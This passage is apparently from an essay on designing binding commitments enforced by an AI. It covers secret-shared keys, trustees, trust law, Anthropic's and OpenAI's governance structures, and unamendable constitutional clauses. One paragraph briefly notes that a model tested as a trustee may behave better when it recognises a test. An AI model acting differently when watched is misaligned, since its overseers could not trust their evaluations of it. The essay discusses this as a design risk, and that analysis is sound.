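A patient thief could also copy one share each decade and have five by the end of the ban. To prevent this, holders can refresh their shares without changing the key. In the earlier example, they add a random curve that equals zero at *x* = 0, such as 2*x*² + 3*x*. The five shares change from 1, 8, 6, 6 and 8 to 6, 0, 0, 6 and 7. The first three holders still recover 7, since 3 × 6 − 3 × 0 + 0 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11. A thief who combines the first holder's old share with the new shares of the second and third gets 3 instead of 7. If the holders refresh every year, the thief has to collect five shares within the same year.

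Refreshing works only if holders destroy their old shares. Five retired members who each kept their share from the same year could still rebuild the key and lift the ban. Separate keys for each member avoid this, because the AI can stop accepting the key of someone who has left.

The AI then needs a current list of valid keys, and anyone who can edit the list can lift the ban by adding seven keys of their own. Changing the list should therefore require at least as many signatures and as long a wait as a release. But if too many holders die or lose their keys, the rest can't authorise a release or replacements, so the nine need to appoint successors while enough of them can still sign.

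## Giving an independent trustee the power to release

In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who expects to inherit vast estates in a few years. The man is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. In middle age he does ask, and Parfit examines whether he can release her from the promise.

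The wife is a kind of trustee, an independent party with power to grant or refuse release. Unlike custodians who merely hold keys, she has to decide whether a release is a good idea. But a trustee also needs a standard to judge by, and her husband gave her none. His document contained a release rule, but she had promised never to use it.

### Which self the wife should obey

Most people think that whoever received a promise can waive it, as long as they are of sound mind. A friend who has promised to keep cigarettes from a smoker can ignore the smoker's begging, because addiction clouds judgement, and Parfit treats Odysseus at the mast the same way. The landowner, however, is of sound mind and disagrees with his younger self, so by the ordinary rule he can release his wife from her promise, and she is then free to consent.

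Parfit describes another way for her to see it. On what he calls the Complex View of personal identity, a person's survival consists in psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character. These connections come in degrees and usually weaken over the years, so it may be accurate to divide one life into successive selves, much as historians divide Russia's past into the Empire and the Soviet Union. If the young man ceased to exist when he lost his ideals, his middle-aged successor can't release her from a promise she made to someone else. She is like someone who promised a dying friend to look after his children. Parfit says the Complex View makes this description more plausible but doesn't prove it.

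*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) uses Parfit's own reasoning against his argument. Parfit accepts that nobody can bind another person by a promise, so if the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away the older man's inheritance. The wife has changed over twenty years too, so her own promise may have lapsed or weakened. The husband has also kept many of his memories, projects and traits. She made her promise to the whole man and not only to the socialist in him, so he should keep some power to release her. Beck also follows the reasoning to the conclusion that the marriage vows have lapsed, which would make her a widow and no longer the wife whose consent the document requires.

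In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard instead faults the young man for treating his future self as an opponent to outmanoeuvre rather than as someone whose reasons might be good.

Beck's first objection seems right, and it applies even more strongly to the nine people who banned settlement of other star systems. By year forty, successors will hold most of the seats, and they are different people from the founders on any theory of identity. They promised nothing, so a trustee who refuses to release them needs a better reason than the founders' wishes. The wife had such a reason, because the peasants would lose the land if she consented. She could weigh that loss without deciding whether her husband was still the same person.

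The reasons the trustee should weigh depend on which of the three purposes the commitment serves. If the ban only guards the nine against temptation, the trustee should ask whether anything is clouding their judgement. If it also protects a rival or people not yet born, the trustee has to consider them too, even if the nine are thinking clearly.

### What trust law lets people undo

Courts have long dealt with trusts whose beneficiaries want something different from what the settlor, the person who set up the trust, intended. English and American courts reached opposite decisions on very similar facts.

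In *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), a man had left stock to trustees, who were to hold it and add the dividends to it until Daniel Vautier turned 25. Vautier asked for it at 21, and the English court let him have it because it was already his and nobody else would benefit from the delay. Under the rule named after the case, adult beneficiaries of sound mind who together own the whole interest can end a trust, whatever the person who created it wanted.

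In *Claflin v Claflin* (1889), a father had left his son $10,000 at age 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. The son sued for all of it before he was 25. The Massachusetts court refused because the father had chosen the delay and it broke no law. Under the Claflin doctrine, beneficiaries can't end a trust early if a material purpose of the settlor is still unfulfilled.

If the nine are the only people their ban protects, the English rule would let them lift it whenever they all agreed. A trustee would help them resist temptation only under something like the Claflin doctrine. But many American states soften that doctrine by letting a living settlor and all the beneficiaries end the trust together, even if that defeats its purpose. Copying this exception would let the founders lift the ban together, but the option would end when they died. Their successors would face a stricter rule,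 although the founders' reasons would by then be older and probably weaker.

The English rule requires the consent of everyone with an interest, and people not yet born can't give it. Since 1958, English courts have been able to consent for them if the change benefits them. This is a good model for a trustee who protects future generations, because the trustee has to show how those generations would benefit, not just that people now alive are content.

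Charitable trusts have no owners who could end them, so courts use a doctrine called cy-près, roughly "as near as possible". If a charity's purpose becomes impossible or impracticable, the court redirects the money to a similar purpose. In *Jackson v Phillips* (1867), decided after slavery was abolished, a Massachusetts court redirected money from a bequest for ending slavery to the education of freed people.

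Courts are much less willing to act when a purpose is still possible but has become a poor use of the money. Beryl Buck left oil shares worth around $10 million for charitable purposes in Marin County, a rich area near San Francisco, and they grew to more than $300 million. The foundation in charge asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby, and in 1986 a Californian judge refused. A trustee who applied this standard would keep the space ban in force for as long as it was possible to obey, which is nearly always. Cy-près is more useful as a way to change a commitment instead of ending it. For example, the trustee could allow scientific probes but keep the ban on claiming territory.

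Some trusts also have a protector, who watches the trustee and may be able to veto decisions or replace the trustee. The protector could misuse these powers too. In *Re Skeats' Settlement* (1889), an English court held that people with power to choose trustees had to use it for the good of the trust and could not appoint themselves. Judges have disagreed about how closely a protector with a veto should review the trustee's decisions. In 2021 a Bermudian court held that the protector should check only that a reasonable trustee could have made the decision, while a court in Jersey wanted the protector to exercise independent judgement. The nine should settle this in the text, since a protector who checks only for reasonableness would catch a corrupt trustee but let a mistaken one through.

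### Directives for a future illness

In psychiatry, people can bind themselves and have someone else decide whether the binding applies. A person with bipolar disorder can write a self-binding directive while well, describing the signs of an episode and asking doctors to treat them during one even if they refuse. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008.

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Tania Gergel and colleagues, 2021) analysed written answers from 565 people in the United Kingdom who reported having bipolar disorder. Of these, 82% endorsed self-binding directives, 12% rejected them and the rest were ambivalent. Among supporters, 89% mainly argued that illness distorts their thinking and decisions. Opponents raised practical and human rights concerns, and some thought that their wishes when unwell were just as valid as their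 wishes when well.

This is decent evidence that many people who know what it is like to lose their judgement want someone to overrule them when it happens. But the respondents were volunteers, and only about 60% of those who completed the survey wrote an answer to this question. Few of them could have tried the proposal they were judging. The survey can't show how people feel after doctors have enforced a directive against them, or how often doctors mistake an ordinary change of mind for an episode.

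The nine are in a weaker position than these patients. Someone who has had several episodes can compare what they wanted during each one with what they wanted afterwards, and can revise the directive whenever they are well. The nine have never been through a race for the stars, so they don't know how temptation would affect them. If the temptation lasts twenty years, there may be no period free of it in which to ask them what they want.

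### Writing the mandate

In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (2019), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe surveyed legal tools for agreements that people make before advanced AI arrives and want to keep working afterwards. The parties can't list all the possible futures, don't know which one they will get, and may find it utterly unfamiliar. O'Keefe proposes leaving some decisions to people who will know more, but constraining those decisions in advance.

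Several familiar tools make agreements flexible. An option keeps an offer open so that the other side can accept it later. Doctrines of impossibility excuse people when circumstances change drastically. Later events determine what a loose standard, such as "reasonable care", requires. The parties can also agree to renegotiate, or to accept a third party's ruling. Trustee release combines a third party's ruling with a standard for making it. O'Keefe accepts that flexibility may not be worth having if a powerful party could exploit it, so the choice of standard matters a good deal.

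A trustee can judge changed facts more easily than any other ground for release. Under treaty law, a state can leave a treaty over changed circumstances only if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis for its consent, and the change radically transforms its remaining duties. Hungary used this argument to try to escape a 1977 agreement to build dams on the Danube. In 1997 the International Court of Justice found that the fall of communism, the project's worsening economics and new environmental knowledge were not enough. The nine could make the trustee's work easier by listing at the outset the facts their ban rests on, for instance that no rival has launched and that Earth is habitable. When one of those facts stops being true, the trustee should lean towards release.

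Changed values are harder to judge, because temptation usually looks like reflection to the person who is tempted. One test is to remove any profit from the release. If the Russian landowner now thinks that small farms will ruin the peasants, he should be just as happy for the land to go to a well-run cooperative. If he wants to revoke the document only when he gets to keep the estates, his wife has reason to suspect that he is doing it for the land. The trustee could offer the nine a release under which they and their heirs may never own a star. The trustee could also check whether their arguments convince informed people who have nothing to gain.

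If the claim is that the ban was a mistake from the start, the trustee has to decide whether it was unwise given what people could have known when they adopted it. Decades of hindsight make this difficult, so the nine should give the trustee their reasons, forecasts and dissenting opinions on the first day.

The mandate should also state how sure the trustee must be. If *p* is the probability that release is justified, and *R* and *K* are again the losses from wrongful release and wrongful retention, release has the lower expected loss when

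*p* > *R*/(*R* + *K*).

To minimize expected harm, a trustee needs to be at least 50% confident that release is justified if a wrongful release and a wrongful refusal are equally bad, 91% if a wrongful release is ten times as bad, and 99% if it is a hundred times as bad. A phrase such as "clearly justified" could mean any of these thresholds.

A trustee's judgement doesn't have to be much better than a member's to be useful, but it has to rest on separate information. Suppose the nine voters from the earlier example, each right 70% of the time, are joined by a trustee who is right 80% of the time and must agree to any release. As before, one mistaken request in ten may come with a forgery that has a 90% chance of fooling each member.

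| Rule | Wrongful release, no forgeries | Wrongful release, some forgeries | Wrongful retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 votes | 9.9% | 19% | 9.9% |
| 6 votes | 2.5% | 12% | 27% |
| 5 votes and a trustee whom the forgeries fool as often as members | 2.0% | 11% | 28% |
| 5 votes and a trustee who checks independently | 2.0% | 3.8% | 28% |

The trustee helps about as much as one extra vote when there are no forgeries. When there are, a trustee with separate sources cuts wrongful releases to less than a third of the figure for the six-vote rule, while one who reads the same reports as the members barely helps. The nine members should therefore pay for the trustee's own telescopes and investigators before they pay extra for someone distinguished.

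They also have to decide whether a trustee's silence counts as a yes or a no to release. American law treats a president's silence both ways. A bill that the president neither signs nor vetoes within ten days, not counting Sundays, becomes law if Congress is in session but dies if Congress has adjourned. Suppose the trustee fails to answer one request in ten, because of illness or an empty seat. Counting silence as no raises wrongful retention in the example from 28% to 35%. Counting it as yes raises wrongful release only from 2.0% to 2.8%, but kidnapping the trustee would then remove the only outside check on release. For the space ban, silence should count as no, but the request should pass to a substitute after sixty days. For an order to retaliate, silence should probably count as yes.

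There is no very good way to choose who appoints the trustee. If the nine do, they will tend to pick a friend. If the ban exists to reassure the rival, the rival should have a say, and if it protects people who can't speak for themselves, an outside body should appoint some of the trustees. Removal needs as much care as appointment, because if five of the nine can dismiss the trustee, they can keep replacing trustees until one agrees to release them. Andrew Jackson did something similar in 1833, when he wanted to stop depositing federal money in the Bank of the United States but the law left that decision to the Treasury secretary. He moved one unwilling secretary to another post, dismissed the next for refusing, and appointed a third, who stopped the deposits.

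### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has set up a trust for a much broader commitment, to develop AI for the long-term benefit of humanity while also earning money for investors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, five trustees with no financial interest in the company hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove directors. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Because the trust serves a purpose instead of named beneficiaries, nobody can end it the way Vautier ended his.

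The designers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust wanted the arrangement to resist attempts to get around it when the stakes were high, but they doubted they had got everything right the first time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the company's outside counsel, describes three ways to amend it. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also do so, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board. Or a supermajority of stockholders can amend it without the trustees, as a "failsafe" against them. The required supermajority grows over time, on the theory that the stakes will rise and the need for experiments will fall. Neither account gives the size of the supermajority.

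The critique *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* focuses on this override and on the power of the company and its larger long-standing stockholders to enforce the trust in court. Both powers belong to people whom the trust is supposed to restrain. The override is defensible because someone has to be able to stop rogue trustees. But the trust is also meant to protect the public, who have no part in either process.

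Outsiders could not easily check the terms. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong user loops (2026) found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation, as of early October, that let stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. The override was presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

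Anthropic became a publicly traded company in November 2026. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for its share sale keeps the trust's right to elect a majority of directors, gives the seven founders together 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and gives employees a class of stock that votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that ordinary stockholders will generally be unable to affect any vote.

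The founders' special share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the company that holds it, ending their control, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date. Once the founders' share is gone, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover of the board harder. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The nine could similarly let the trustee's power grow as the founders die, but the most power would then go to trustees no founder had chosen.

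The founders and employees are probably less eager than outside investors to trade safety for profit. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. But they run the company that the trust oversees, so a better override would also need the consent of someone outside the company.

The trust has lost its board majority once without anybody overriding it. Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April 2026. In May another trust-appointed director, Jay Kreps, resigned. Five months later, loops found the seat still empty. The board was split three to three, and the chief executive could break ties.

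The trustees' power is also indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They can replace directors who approve a dangerous model but can't block it themselves. The nine need a trustee who rules on the request itself, because a launch could happen while a trustee was still looking for better directors.

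### The attorneys general and OpenAI

OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 was closer to a release. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a business that capped investors' returns. To drop the caps and convert the business into an ordinary stock company with a public mission, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. State attorneys general protect charitable assets for the public and can sue to stop their misuse. In October 2025 both agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions.

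*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the main terms. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. A memorandum with California's attorney general gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. She also obtained a right to advance notice of major governance changes.

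Unlike a trustee who can only say yes or no, the two officials could attach conditions. They let OpenAI out of its old structure and got specific safety powers in return. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the result was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she also pointed out that many people sit on both boards, that the potential profits are very large, and that outsiders can't easily judge how well the company governs itself because it doesn't have to publish much.

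OpenAI has separated some of the roles. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits on the foundation's board only. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and observes the commercial board without a vote.

Under OpenAI's procedure, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the release goes ahead unless the committee intervenes. This may be reasonable for a company that releases models every few months, but it depends on committee members noticing a problem in time and being willing to risk a conflict over it.

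Attorneys general suit the role of trustee in some ways. Voters elect them in both states, their offices outlast any one holder, and they can act for people who have no right to sue. But they have many other duties, and they depend on the company for most of what they know about it. The attorneys general of two American states could also hardly represent everyone with an interest in the galaxy.

### An AI as trustee

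Moorhouse's paper for Forethought on early agreements suggests a voiding clause, under which the parties agree to cancel their deal if a specified future AI model concludes that it was poorly conceived when they made it. Courts cancel contracts for duress, mistake or extreme unfairness, but not for poor judgement alone, which a voiding clause could cover. Moorhouse calls voluntary clauses an easy win, though the people most likely to make a terrible deal would not benefit unless the law required the clause.

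Moorhouse explains how such a ruling might work in a related case, a wager between two people on an open question in ethics. They choose a developer they both roughly trust and agree in advance on the date and the exact wording of the question. The developer's model first has to pass tests of fairness, openness and rigour. It then studies the question and rules for one side, or cancels the deal if it can't decide. An AI has no personal relationship with either party, and its biases may be easier to audit than a human arbiter's.

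The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has suggested extending the idea to the whole deal. At its furthest, this would let the later model write the terms that the parties would have agreed to if they had understood their situation. They would then need to agree now only on the model and the question to ask it. But a model that can rewrite everything could replace the commitment instead of checking it. The nine might adopt a ban on settling the stars and find in year twenty that the model has replaced it with a plan for settling them and given good reasons for the change. A power only to cancel is safer, because at worst it returns the parties to where they were before the deal. Even that is dangerous for the space ban, since cancelling it permits a launch.

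An AI trustee has a large advantage over a human one because the nine can test it thoroughly before they adopt the ban. They could show it 1,000 invented requests that they know to be mistaken, which is more than a human would agree to review. If it grants none of them, they can be 95% confident that it would grant fewer than about 0.3% of requests of that kind. But real requests may differ from the invented ones, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

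Both a present and a future model have drawbacks as trustee. Anyone who later wants the stars can't influence a copy that the nine freeze on the first day, but its knowledge and ethics will be decades out of date. A future model may be much wiser, but whoever trains it will have had twenty years to learn what question it will face. The nine could brief the frozen copy thoroughly, put the question to both models, and send the case to human trustees if the two disagree. Neither model should be the enforcing AI, because it would then be deciding whether to keep obeying its own orders.

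The wording of the question also matters, because the same model could give different answers to "Was this ban a mistake?" and "Is there enough reason to end this ban?" on the same evidence. Moorhouse expects the choice of model and prompt to become a separate negotiation. The nine should hold that negotiation before anyone knows which answer they will want.

### Capture, drift and rule by trustee

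A trustee who relies on the principals for information can become captive to them, even without taking a bribe. Anthropic's trustees have a broad right to request the information they need, but Morley and colleagues note that the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. These exceptions are sensible, but they let the company make the first decision about what the trustees see.

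Outright collusion is easier to deter if there are several trustees. If each of five has an independent 10% chance of being willing to sell their vote, the chance that a majority would sell is only 0.9%. But trustees who choose their own successors aren't independent for long, since a faction with three seats can fill the other two. The nine could let different bodies fill different seats, or draw a panel by lot from a long list after each request arrives, so nobody knows in advance whom to bribe.

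Drift can happen with honest trustees. Of the five whom Anthropic named in 2023, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, was still serving in October 2026. At that rate each seat would change hands about 13 times during a fifty-year ban. The first five included Christiano, who had founded a research group on AI alignment. The other three serving in October were the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, though its members may well be excellent trustees. Three years is a short record, and some early departures may have been unusual. Longer terms would slow the turnover. The nine could also require each new trustee to study the founding file and the reasons for every past ruling, which would at least make a change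 of direction visible.

Trustees also tend to be too cautious, because people will blame them for a disastrous launch but hardly notice a good launch that never happened. If a trustee expects 20 times as much blame for a wrongful release as for a wrongful refusal, replacing losses with blame in the earlier formula gives a threshold of 95%, even if the nine intended 50%. Publishing the reasons for each refusal helps a little. The nine could also make refusals expire after ten years unless a newly chosen panel renews them, so that keeping the ban also requires a decision.

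An enforcing AI makes these problems more serious because it removes the pressures that keep human trustees in check. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and four days later he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The episode showed how weak a board's legal powers can be in practice, but also that employees and investors could overrule a board they had lost confidence in. An AI ordered to obey the trustees would ignore a revolt. Five trustees could keep everyone on Earth for as long as the ban lasted, and they could charge for their consent.

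The nine can limit this by keeping the trustee's powers narrow. The trustee should only answer requests that others file, and should have no power to start a release or give the AI any other order. It is harder to rule out letting the trustee attach conditions to a release, since conditions were the best part of what the attorneys general obtained from OpenAI. But a trustee who can set any condition could demand anything, even a planet. The nine could prevent this by drawing up a list of conditions in advance, such as one uncrewed probe before any fleet, and letting the trustee choose only from that list.

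## Unamendable clauses and changes to the release rule itself

A founding document sets the voting threshold, the waiting period and the trustee's mandate, and someone will eventually want to amend it. Suppose lifting the ban on settling other star systems takes seven of the nine votes and a 180-day wait, but any five members can amend the document at a meeting, as in many clubs. On Monday, five members change "seven votes" to "five" and "180 days" to "one day". On Tuesday they request release, and on Wednesday the enforcing AI lifts the ban. The AI has followed the amended release rule exactly, and the other four members could not stop it.

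California's voters carried out a two-step attack of this kind in 2000. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson 2000) explains that school bonds needed two thirds of the vote, while a ballot measure to change that requirement needed only a simple majority. Proposition 39 lowered the requirement to 55% and passed with 53.4%, too little to approve a school bond under either rule.

To carry out the attack, the nine must meet the requirements for changing the rule and then those of the new rule, which they can write to require almost nothing. So lifting a commitment is only as hard as satisfying the release rule or changing it, whichever is easier. Changing the rule must therefore be at least as hard as getting a release under it. The amendment procedure needs the same protection, or the five members could amend it first.

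Comparing vote counts isn't enough to check this. If release takes seven votes and the rival's consent, but eight members can change the document, those eight could delete the consent requirement and then release themselves. It is safer to require anyone who weakens a condition to satisfy it first. Members would then need the rival's consent to remove the consent requirement, and would have to wait 180 days before shortening the 180-day wait. Definitions need the same protection, because members could otherwise avoid the commitment without a release by redefining "settlement" to exclude bases with fewer than a million people.

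Even a document that meets this requirement can allow a release that never had seven supporters. Seven members might lower the threshold to five because two seats are often empty, without intending to settle anything. Years later, five members who want to settle can use the lower threshold. This is a good reason to require eight votes to loosen the rule, and to delay the change until some of the seats have new members.

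El Salvador's constitution required two successive legislatures to approve any amendment, until the governing party used that procedure once to remove the requirement. *From Term Limits to No Limits* (Olmedo, 2025) describes how an outgoing legislature voted on 29 April 2024 to let a single legislature amend the constitution. The election had taken place that February, so voters had no chance to react before the new legislature ratified the change in January 2025. Amnesty International's *Ratification of the constitutional reform deepens the risk of human rights abuses* (2025) warned that the change drastically reduced the space for debate on fundamental decisions. Six months after ratification, President Nayib Bukele's party and its allies used the new procedure to allow indefinite re-election, extend presidential terms to six years and abolish the second round of voting, as *El Salvador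 approves indefinite presidential reelection and extends terms to 6 years* (Alemán, 2025) reported.

The release rule also needs a limit on how easily it can be tightened. Some proposals for rules built into AI chips make tightening easier than loosening. If five of the nine members could raise the release threshold from seven votes to nine, they could make the ban nearly irrevocable. A simple remedy is to require as many votes to raise the threshold as the new threshold would demand. Raising it to nine would then take all nine members, and no faction could set a threshold higher than the number of votes it has.

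### Whether a rule can change itself

If it takes seven votes to change the seven-vote rule, the rule applies to itself. The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued that such a change is logically impossible. The philosopher Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, lays out the reasoning as a deduction, which for the nine would go like this:

- Rule: a change is valid if, and only if, at least seven members vote for it.
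- Fact: seven members have voted that five votes will be enough from now on.
- Conclusion: a change is valid if five members vote for it.

The conclusion contradicts the rule it came from, because a change with five votes would be valid under one and invalid under the other. A valid deduction from consistent premises cannot contradict any of them.

Ross argued that a new amendment rule still gets its authority from the old rule, which it contradicts, even if the old rule stops applying the moment the new one starts. That timing only prevents a conflict between two laws in force at once. He proposed an unwritten rule above the constitution, roughly "obey the present amendment clause until it names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on". This lets the written clause change without contradiction, but only because the unwritten rule can never change.

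Suber agrees that the contradiction is real but denies that it matters to lawyers. Forty-seven of the 50 American states have used their amendment clauses to amend those same clauses, and courts and citizens treat the results as law. Suber argues that a rule is valid because people and officials accept it in practice, and they can accept an illogical one. If every valid law needed an earlier and higher law to authorise it, as Ross's principle requires, no legal system could ever have started. Suber concludes that law can contain paradoxes but no rule can be immutable, because later generations can always stop accepting a rule that was declared permanent.

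Suber seems right about law, but an enforcing AI is closer to Ross's picture. The threshold might be a number stored in the AI's memory, which a fixed program reads and replaces when the conditions for a change are met. Changing the threshold from seven to five involves no contradiction, because the program that governs the change stays the same. But that program is then the permanent rule Suber objected to, and it keeps running whether or not anyone still accepts it. If the founders write their rule in ordinary language instead, they should state that it applies to itself. Otherwise an AI that reasons as Ross did might reject a proper change.

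Banning self-amendment would not stop people from using two amendment procedures to change each other, alternating until both are as people want them. Suber calls this the see-saw method. Suppose the nine have an ordinary route to release and a faster one for emergencies, and neither can alter itself. Members could still use the emergency route to loosen the ordinary one. The requirement that a change be at least as hard as release therefore has to cover each route separately.

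The puzzle also means the nine must decide whether to let seven members vote that nobody may ever lift the ban. Suber uses a distinction that the philosopher J. L. Mackie drew for an all-powerful god. A god with continuing omnipotence can always do anything except give up that power, while a god with self-embracing omnipotence can also give it up permanently. Suber thinks self-embracing omnipotence never quite exists in law, because a later generation can repeal whatever an earlier one declared permanent. It could exist if an AI enforced the ban, and seven members could then make the ban permanent in an afternoon.

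### Which rules members will want to keep

Barbera and Jackson's model shows when people with the power to change a voting rule will want to use it. Each voter will later support some proposed change with probability *p* and oppose it otherwise, and the voters choose a rule before they know which it will be. A voter gets 1 if the later vote goes their way and 0 if it doesn't. If a change needs *s* votes, a voter's chance of getting their way is

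*p* × (chance that at least *s* − 1 others support the change) + (1 − *p*) × (chance that at most *s* − 1 others support it).

A constitution is a pair of numbers (*s*, *S*), where *s* is the number of votes needed to decide ordinary matters and *S* is the number needed to change *s*. It is self-stable if no other value of *s* could win *S* votes against the current one.

One of their examples has five voters:

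| Voters | Chance of supporting a change | Preferred rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 2 votes |
| 4 | 3/8 | 3 votes |
| 5 | 3/16 | 4 votes |

Suppose changing the rule takes the same number of votes as an ordinary decision. If the rule is three votes, the first three voters will lower it to two, but the last two voters can then raise it back to three. A four-vote rule doesn't last either, because four voters prefer three, and nobody wants one or five. So this group never settles on a rule. It could settle on a three-vote rule if changing it took four votes, because only three voters want to lower it and only one wants to raise it. The stakes are tiny, since the first three voters get their way 68.0% of the time under a two-vote rule and 67.8% under a three-vote rule.

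The same formula reproduces the two-step attack. Suppose five of the nine each have a 90% chance of favouring release when the vote comes, and the other four each have a 10% chance. The five would most like a threshold of three votes, and the four would most like seven. A seven-vote threshold won't last if five votes can change the rule, but it is self-stable if changing the rule takes six or more.

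In the model, if all voters have the same chance of supporting a change, they all prefer a simple majority rule, even when each is almost certain to oppose the change. This is because, for any split of the votes, a given voter is more likely to be on the larger side than the smaller. Nine such voters would therefore vote unanimously to replace a seven-vote rule with a five-vote rule.

However, this result assumes that an unwanted change is as bad as an unwanted refusal, which seems wrong for something as permanent as settling the stars. When six members support release and three oppose it, a member is twice as likely to support it as to oppose it. When seven support it and two oppose it, a member is 3.5 times as likely to support it. Similar members would therefore choose a seven-vote rule if they thought an unwanted release was between 2 and 3.5 times as bad as an unwanted refusal. If their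 successors see less difference between the two harms, they will want to lower the threshold even if they are as likely as the founders to support release.

Barbera and Jackson prove that requiring a simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for changing the rule is self-stable for every possible group. A two-thirds requirement for changing the rule can fail. In a group of 16 in which 11 members almost always want change and five almost never do, the 11 have enough votes to lower the threshold for ordinary decisions below a majority, and they would do so. But unanimity lets any one member block a sensible correction, and Barbera and Jackson stress that they are predicting which constitutions survive, not which are good. In their model, voters also never die or leave, whereas the nine will have successors with different views.

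### Eternity clauses in Germany, India and Honduras

An eternity clause is a constitutional provision that may not be amended, even by a unanimous vote. Roznai (2014), in a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, found such clauses in 17% of the national constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, 27% of those adopted between 1945 and 1988, and more than half of those adopted since.

The best-known example is Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law of 1949. It forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' basic role in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The drafters remembered the Enabling Act of 1933, which had let Hitler dismantle the previous constitution while appearing to act legally. They did not expect the clause to stop another dictator, but Thomas Dehler, later the country's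 first justice minister, said its purpose was to keep such a person from claiming to have acted legally.

Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law doesn't list itself among the things it protects from amendment, though most German scholars treat it as protected by implication. Suber, in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*, gives a wording that makes such protection explicit: "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended." Portugal's 1976 constitution shows why explicit protection matters. Its drafters, writing after a left-wing revolution, put 15 principles beyond amendment, including collective ownership of the main means of production. Parliament amended the list in the 1980s, when these limits became inconvenient.

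India's constitution has no eternity clause, but its Supreme Court created a similar limit on amendments. In *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973), the court held by seven votes to six that Parliament could amend any article but could not destroy the constitution's "basic structure". Three years later, under Indira Gandhi's emergency rule, Parliament amended the amendment clause to declare its power unlimited and to stop courts from reviewing amendments. The court struck down both changes in *Minerva Mills* (1980), reasoning that Parliament could not use a limited power to give itself an unlimited one.

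This is the best judicial answer so far to a two-step attack, and the judges gave it although no text required it. But the court has never fully listed what belongs to the basic structure, and Parliament cannot overrule the court. That may be tolerable when judges retire at 65. If the nine let the enforcing AI decide which parts of the ban were basic, the AI could add to its own orders and nobody could correct it.

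Honduras had one of the world's strictest eternity clauses until judges removed it. The 1982 constitution limited presidents to a single four-year term, made that limit unamendable and, in Article 42, stripped citizenship from anyone who promoted re-election. ConstitutionNet's *Honduras* links these provisions closely to the 2009 coup against President Manuel Zelaya. Those who forced him out contended that he wanted to end the ban on second terms.

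In April 2015 the constitutional chamber of Honduras's Supreme Court lifted the ban on presidential re-election. According to *Report on Term-Limits Part I*, 15 members of congress, almost all from the National Party, brought one of the two cases, and former president Rafael Callejas brought the other. According to the political scientist Marsteintredet, the chamber declared the ban, the clause protecting it and the loss of citizenship all inapplicable because it found that they conflicted with free speech and with rights in other articles and in treaties. The vote was 5–0, though Fox News' *Honduras high court voids ban on presidential re-election* reported that one judge changed sides later that day. President Juan Orlando Hernández, of the National Party, won a second term in 2017.

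Unlike the Indian judges, the Honduran chamber set aside part of the original constitution rather than a later amendment. *From an Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendment to an Unconstitutional Constitution* examines whether courts should ever have that power. *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits*, a post on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, points out that the judges relied on doctrines meant to defend democracy and may have undermined it by doing so. Still, a rule that strips people of citizenship for arguing against it is hard to defend. It also makes wrongful retention more likely, since nobody can safely explain why the rule should be repealed.

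### How well eternity clauses work

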